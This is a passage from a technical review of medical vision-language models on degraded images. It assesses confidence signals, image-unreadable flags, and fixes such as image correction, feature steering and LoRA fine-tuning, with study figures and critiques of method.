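An average also cannot show whether wrong answers get less agreement than right ones. Two models can both have an accuracy of 0.6 and a mean confidence of 0.8. One might separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, with a confidence of 1 on every right answer and 0.5 on every wrong one, while the other has a confidence of 0.8 on every answer.

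Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, did measure this separation, though without degrading the images. They tested 12 models on 1,680 questions from GMAI-MMBench, one of the collections behind MedQ-Deg. The entropy of the votes across ten answers, essentially the same measure as in MedQ-Deg, had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.66. Agreement is a weak guide to which answers are right, even without added artifacts.

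### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A tester can also prompt the model for its stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, or read the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Token probabilities require only one run, but not every commercial service provides them.

In tests by Fazla and colleagues, the probability a model gave to the letter of its chosen option was among the best measures for telling right answers from wrong ones in 11 of the 12 models. Its AUROC was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B but only 0.58 for the small version of MedGemma. For the same MedGemma model, this probability differed from accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average. Token probabilities are therefore better for ranking cases than for estimating the chance that an answer is right.

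No published test appears to compare stated confidence and token probabilities on the same degraded medical images. The closest comparison, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026), uses photographs of food. It tested two small models on 100 multiple-choice questions about images degraded in six ways at three strengths. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. SmolVLM rarely gave a confidence number.

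For Qwen2-VL-2B, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.69 under the strongest glare. Some of the other results rest on very few errors. On the clean photographs, the AUROC was 0.92 for token probabilities and 0.49 for stated confidence, but the model's accuracy was 99%, so both figures depend on a single wrong answer.

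Stated confidence and token probability were both unreliable when Ferdous made the photographs very dark and noisy. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while stated confidence stayed at 0.87 and the mean token probability fell by only 0.06. The AUROC of the token probabilities dropped to 0.62, which was no longer clearly better than chance.

Hao and Floresca report token probabilities for medical images degraded only with noise and blur. They took 128 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently on clean images, then degraded the images in 14 steps, ending with an all-black image. They counted an answer as confident if the entropy of the option probabilities was below 0.30. An entropy of 0.30 corresponds to a probability of about 91% for one option if a single other option has the rest.

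The researchers looked most closely at the first step where no more than half of the answers were still both right and confident. At that step, MedGemma got 22 answers wrong under noise and was confident in 8 of them. Under blur, it got 25 wrong and was confident in 11. A hospital that sent every unsure answer to a doctor would catch 14 errors under either noise or blur. It would also send the doctor at least 22 right answers, because 86 were still right and at most 64 of those were confident.

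MedGemma became less confident as the images got worse, and its uncertainty would have flagged more than half of these errors. Part of this drop comes from how the questions were selected, since MedGemma started out confident on all of them. As with the dark food photographs, the warning was least reliable on the most degraded images. On blurred skin photographs, about a quarter of the wrong answers were confident at the corresponding step, but 78.5% were confident beyond it.

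Training can make a model's stated confidence more informative, but it may not show which answers to trust when images are badly degraded. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained MedGemma to state a confidence that follows its accuracy, high on OmniMedVQA (81% right) and low on MedXpertQA (23% right). On MedXpertQA, where the model did little better than guessing, right and wrong answers got similar confidence. A badly degraded image can also push a model towards guessing, so the trained model's confidence might be suitably low on average but still similar for right and wrong answers.

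In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn that training a model's answers and stated confidence together can push the confidence towards either extreme. They propose replacing the image with another real one and checking whether confidence falls when the answer changes from right to wrong. A tester could run the same check with a degraded version of the original image.

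### Saying that an image is unreadable

The clearest warning would be a response that the image is unreadable. Cheng and colleagues measured how often models gave this response to images with strong artifacts, which are meant to be ungradable. The average rate was 19.4% for brain MRI, 12.8% for OCT and 11.5% for chest X-rays.

Flagging rates varied widely between models and faults. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 82.5% of brain scans with strong motion and 94.5% of those with strong noise, but none of those with strong rotation. GPT-4o flagged 23.0% of the scans with strong motion. MedGemma did better on eye images, flagging 69.0% of OCT images with a strong bias field and 78.0% of retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had marked as ungradable.

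The averages probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. They include rotated images, which are still readable, and don't count refusals or referrals to a specialist, although either would stop a hospital from acting on a bad image. But the rate covers only strongly degraded images, so a model that flagged every image would score 100%. A fair test should also report how often the model flags clean and mildly degraded images.

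The prompt can keep a model from giving a warning. When Cheng and colleagues allowed only a category such as "diseased" or "normal" as the answer, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 5.1% of the very noisy brain scans. It flagged 62.9% when it could answer in free text. The paper gives the same figure and confidence interval for this version on scans with strong motion, so one of the two may be an error. A low rate under the restricted prompt is weak evidence of what the model can detect, because the model had to break the instructions to give a warning. MedQ-Deg's prompt has the same limitation, since it accepts only a single letter.

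Adding an "I don't know" option helps only if the model chooses it because it can't answer with confidence. Hao and Floresca told MedGemma to use the option that way. Given a black image, MedGemma chose it for all 256 questions about retinal photographs, 15 of the 128 VQA-RAD questions and none of the 346 about skin lesions. When they moved the option from the end of the list to the beginning or the middle, MedGemma stopped choosing it for the retinal questions. Testers should therefore repeat such questions with the options in a different order.

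Asking models directly about image quality doesn't give reliable answers either. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) had 16 open models rate the quality of MediMeta-C images from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the ratings by 20.6% on average, but one model rated mammograms 31% higher with impulse noise added. Telling the models that a clean image came from an old device lowered ratings by 14.7%.

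In MedQ-Bench, Liu and colleagues asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about image quality. The best, GPT-5, answered 69% correctly, compared with 82.5% for human experts and 62.5% for non-experts. Models did worst on mildly degraded images, averaging 56% accuracy, compared with 67% on severely degraded images and 72% on clean ones.

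## Reducing the loss

If a model loses too much accuracy on degraded images, a hospital can retake the image, correct it before the model sees it, adjust the model's internal features, or train the model further.

| Option | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Retake the image | Can recover what the first image lost | Takes time, and adds radiation in CT and X-ray |
| Correct the image | Works with any model, including commercial ones | May remove or invent findings |
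| Adjust internal features | Needs no training | Needs access to the model's internals and examples of each fault |
| Train further | Can also improve accuracy on clean images | Needs suitable images and answers, and may not cover new faults |

### Retaking the image

A retake is the safest choice when the fault has destroyed the evidence, because no software can recover what was there. It works best for avoidable faults, such as a patient who moved or a field of view that was too small, but someone has to notice the fault before the patient leaves. It won't help with streaks from an implant, or with a patient who is too ill to lie still. Some faults don't need a retake. If the CT window is wrong, software can display the same slice with a different window.

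Models often miss bad images, so a measurement is a better basis for deciding whether to rescan than the model's assessment of the image. For brain MRI, Sefercioglu, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Measure Before You Repair*, calibrated simulated motion against 60 MR-ART scans of people who moved, 33 of which radiologists had graded unusable. When motion changed the image by 3.3% of the brightness of white matter, a scan was equally likely to be usable or unusable, so their software recommends a rescan from that level. Half the scans near the threshold would still be usable, and a hospital may want a different threshold for a question about a large tumour than for one about a tiny lesion.

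### Correcting the image first

Most correction studies measure how closely the corrected image matches a clean one, not whether a VLM then answers more questions correctly. *AgentCT* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLM to name the fault in an abdominal CT slice and choose a network to repair it. The VLM named the fault type correctly in 95.7% of cases. When it made mistakes, it usually confused mild low-dose noise with clean images. The table shows the average error in HU. The errors before repair are approximate because they are converted from PSNR, a logarithmic measure of error.

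| Simulated fault | Error before repair | Error after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter dose | 66 HU | 14 HU |
| Tenth of the dose | 108 HU | 18 HU |
| 30 views | 159 HU | 26 HU |
| Titanium implant | 53 HU | 9 HU |
| Gold implant | 303 HU | 36 HU |

These are large improvements, but Chen and colleagues gave each network the type of fault it was built for, so the errors don't include the effect of a wrong choice by the VLM. The errors are also averaged over the whole slice, so they barely reflect what happens to a small lesion. Suppose a lesion 10 mm wide differs from the surrounding liver by 30 HU. It would cover about 160 of the slice's 262,144 pixels, and if the network erased it completely, the error at a quarter of the dose would rise only from 14.40 to 14.42 HU.

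Networks sometimes remove or invent findings. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* reports that many of the best entries in the second fastMRI challenge produced false but realistic features, which SSIM didn't detect. Some turned abnormal structures into seemingly normal ones. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* says that too much smoothing can imitate a sign of cancer, and that faint findings at the edge of the prostate can disappear. In CT, small lesions with low contrast can become harder to see at very low doses even when the measured noise looks good, according to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

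Correction can also help human readers. In *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, readers searched for lesions in realistic test objects scanned at six radiation doses. Their AUROC was 0.724 with deep-learning reconstruction and 0.671 with filtered back-projection. However, deep-learning reconstruction works while the scanner is computing the image, so it has more information than a network that repairs a stored image.

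The closest evidence on VLM answers comes from noisy non-medical images. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used Restormer, a denoising network, on images that a model got right when clean but wrong when noisy. It counted only errors that disappeared when the model received the clean image's features. Denoising corrected 56.5% of these errors for LLaVA and 70.1% for Qwen2-VL. These figures cover only answers that were wrong before denoising, so they don't measure how many right answers denoising spoiled.

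The risk depends on the kind of correction. N4, the usual method for bias fields, estimates a smooth field and divides the image by it. This can't create a small lesion, but it can dim a large one that brightens a whole region. N4 also can't restore tissue that an 8-bit file has clipped to white. Denoising networks change fine detail, so small or faint findings need checking.

For metal artifacts, Chen and colleagues replace only the sinogram readings from X-rays that passed through the implant. A second network then refines the whole slice, so it could still alter how tissue elsewhere appears. *Two Deep Image Reconstructions for a 320-Row CT* identifies metal artifacts as a case where two commercial deep-learning reconstructions may underperform or not yet apply.

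Repairing only the faults an image has works better than running every repair on every image. When Sefercioglu and colleagues ran four repairs (for spikes, ghosting, noise and bias fields) on all 148 of their simulated brain volumes, 11 got worse. Ten of the volumes had nothing to repair, and any change to those counts as harm, so they probably account for most of the 11. Measuring each fault first and repairing only those present made no volume worse and raised the average share of error removed from 52.1% to 62.3%.

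VLMs that chose repairs after seeing the image once removed at most 19.7% of the error. The same models removed at least 60% when they also received the measurements, and 59% to 62% when they could instead try repairs and inspect the results. The order of repairs also matters. In one volume, correcting a spike before ghosting removed 47.7% of the error, while the reverse order removed 96.5%. None of these tools repairs motion, and Sefercioglu and colleagues did not test whether the repairs change a diagnosis.

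A hospital can test a correction by asking the model the same questions about the clean, degraded and corrected versions of each image. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 questions right on clean images, 70 on degraded ones and 75 on corrected ones. The correction may have fixed 5 answers and spoiled none, or fixed 15 and spoiled 10, so the tester should report both counts. The tester should also apply the correction to the clean images, because it will be applied to many clean images in use.

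It may be safer to give the model both the corrupted and the recovered image. *Robust-U1* (2026), which isn't specific to medicine, trains a model to answer from both, so that it can use the corrupted image where the recovered one is ambiguous. With a medical image, the model's input would at least still include a finding that the repair had erased.

### Adjusting the model's internal features

Xu and colleagues leave the image alone and change the vision encoder's output at every layer. Their method needs no training, but it has to be prepared with pairs of clean and degraded images:

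1. Run 100 such pairs through the encoder and save the output of each layer.
2. For each layer and each condition, such as "clean MRI" or "MRI with motion", use K-means to sort the outputs into eight clusters, and store the centre of each. K-means groups outputs that lie close together.
3. Within each cluster of degraded images, subtract the degraded output from the clean output of the same image. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main direction of these differences, and store it as a vector p.
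4. For a new image, find the nearest stored centre at each layer. Each layer votes for the condition of that centre, and the condition with the most votes wins.
5. If the winner is "clean", change nothing. Otherwise, find the nearest cluster for the winning fault at each layer and replace the output f with f + 0.05 · p.
6. Pass the adjusted output to the language model with the question.

The vote in step 4 prevents a mistake at one layer from deciding which fault is identified. Anyone who rebuilds the method should check two details in step 3. PCA normally subtracts the average difference first, which would remove the shift that all the images share. The sign of its result is also arbitrary, so the vector could point away from the clean images.

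The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Fault | Closed questions, unadjusted | Closed questions, adjusted | Gain in free text (ROUGE-1) | Gain on OmniMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI motion | 70.49% | 75.41% | 2.76 | 1.84 |
| MRI aliasing | 54.10% | 60.26% | 13.28 | 4.30 |
| MRI banding | 75.41% | 77.00% | 1.66 | 3.06 |
| CT sparse view | 59.85% | 63.14% | 2.89 | 0.99 |
| CT low dose | 65.91% | 67.92% | 4.57 | 2.47 |
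| X-ray movement | 80.56% | 87.50% | 4.16 | 2.35 |

The method recovered most of the loss from movement in X-rays but only about a quarter of the loss from aliasing and sparse views. The individual gains on closed questions are weak evidence. For example, the rise from 80.56% to 87.50% is five more right answers out of 72. Even if the method turned no right answers wrong, McNemar's exact test gives p = 2/32, or about 0.06.

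All the changes are improvements, however, so some real benefit is likely. The OmniMed accuracies are consistent with 326 questions for MRI, 406 for CT and 425 for X-ray, so the gains there amount to between 4 and 14 more correct answers per artifact.

Changing only the prompt also worked sometimes. One prompting method scored 69.70% on low-dose CT, and another scored 63.64% on sparse views, both slightly above the feature method. But the second prompting method lowered accuracy on X-rays with movement to 63.89%, so prompting was much less reliable.

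The main limit is that Xu and colleagues built the clusters from the same types of simulated fault that they then tested, made by the same procedure. An image with real motion artifacts from another scanner may fall nearest to the wrong fault's cluster or to a clean one. An image with metal streaks has no matching cluster, so the method would either treat it as clean or apply the correction for a different fault. An image with two faults would get a correction for only one.

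The results are probably somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues seem to have used the test questions to choose the number of clusters. They compared several numbers under low-dose noise and chose eight, which had the best ROUGE-1 score, 41.10. They report the same score as the test result. With one cluster, closed accuracy was 61.36%, worse than with no adjustment.

A fairer test would apply clusters built from simulated motion to the real MR-ART scans. It should also include clean images, since Xu and colleagues don't report how often the method adjusts them by mistake. Hospitals can use the method only with models whose internals they can change, which rules out most commercial services.

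### Training on noise

A model can also be trained on degraded images. Shaw and colleagues simulated MRI motion for this purpose in 2019, but none of the main test suites includes a VLM trained on images with artifacts. Such training needs images in which the finding is still visible. If an artifact hides a lesion that the reference answer mentions, the model learns to report lesions that aren't visible.

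*Noise-Aware Visual Representation Learning for Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pratama, Ofoghi and colleagues, June 2026) describes a related method that adds noise to embeddings, not to images. CLIP turns each clean image into an embedding of 512 numbers, and the researchers add Gaussian noise to these. A small network learns to recover the original numbers, and its compressed version of them goes to the language model, GPT-2 XL.

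On SLAKE, average accuracy under three strengths of this noise rose from 64.2% to 73.5%, and accuracy on clean images stayed about the same (74.8% and 75.6%). These figures are for a language model that the researchers also adapted to the task. With the language model left unchanged, average accuracy under noise rose from 47.3% to 71.3%.

The result doesn't show that the model handles scanner faults better. Gaussian noise changes each of the embedding's 512 numbers independently, while a real artifact probably changes many of them together. Xu and colleagues rely on these joint changes when they store a direction for each fault. Pratama and colleagues say that their noise may not represent real imaging artifacts. Training the same network on embeddings of images with simulated motion or low-dose noise would be a more useful test.

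### Does LoRA help or harm?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a large model with fewer resources than full fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns two narrow matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W + AB. If W is 768 × 768, full fine-tuning changes all 589,824 of its numbers. With a rank of 16, A is 768 × 16 and B is 16 × 768, so LoRA trains only 24,576 numbers, about 4% as many.

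Imam and colleagues, who made MediMeta-C, report that LoRA improved robustness, but Cui and colleagues report that LoRA was the least robust of the training methods they compared. Much of this conflict arises because the two teams measured different things.

Imam and colleagues made RobustMedCLIP by fine-tuning BioMedCLIP's image encoder with LoRA on between 1% and 10% of the clean training images. The 10% sample contains about 440 images for chest X-rays but more than 9,000 for retinal OCT scans. On chest X-rays, training on 10% raised accuracy on corrupted images from 38.0% to 50.8%. Accuracy on clean images rose more, from 37.5% to 60.9%, so corruption, which had not reduced accuracy before fine-tuning, now reduced it by about 10 points.

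Their results on blood cells show the same pattern as the training set grows.

| Share of training images | Clean | Corrupted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46.4% | 31.2% | 15.1 |
| 3% | 66.5% | 32.2% | 34.2 |
| 7% | 73.3% | 44.8% | 28.5 |
| 10% | 80.1% | 42.7% | 37.3 |

LoRA mainly taught the model a task it could barely do before, and the model kept some of that skill on corrupted images. That is enough to improve the mean corruption error, the score Imam and colleagues use. Cui and colleagues measure how much performance drops from clean to corrupted images, and on that measure RobustMedCLIP also became less robust.

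The two teams also used different baselines for LoRA. Imam and colleagues compared it with models that had no extra training, while Cui and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning. Both results can be true, because LoRA may be better than no extra training but worse than full fine-tuning.

In segmentation, Cui and colleagues found an average drop in IoU of 0.048 with LoRA and 0.025 with full fine-tuning. Most of this difference comes from SAM-Med2D, one of the two models they tested. Under generic corruptions, SAM-Med2D lost 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning, while MedSAM lost 0.025 and 0.021. On skin and bowel images, MedSAM lost less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

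Training few weights doesn't seem to be the problem alone. SAM-Med2D's adapter, another small add-on, lost 0.029. The LoRA versions also did worse on clean images. SAM-Med2D's average IoU was 0.77 with LoRA and 0.90 with full fine-tuning. The LoRA versions may not have learned the task well enough. Cui and colleagues appear to have used one learning rate for all the methods, and LoRA often needs a higher one than full fine-tuning.

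The largest loss was in visual grounding, where MedGemma with LoRA fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on degraded ones. Cui and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, but they had no fully fine-tuned model to compare it with. The task is also scored strictly. A box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count, so a box of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by just over a third of its width. Classification, which Imam and colleagues tested, has no such requirement. MedGemma's 22.3% was still higher than the 0–10% that the untuned general-purpose models scored on this task.

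Training data probably doesn't explain the conflict, since both teams appear to have trained only on clean images. For the same reason, we can infer little from either result about LoRA trained on degraded images. To test that, a tester would train the same VLM on the same questions with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, once on clean images only and once with degraded images added. Each method should have its own well-chosen learning rate, and the test should include faults absent from training.
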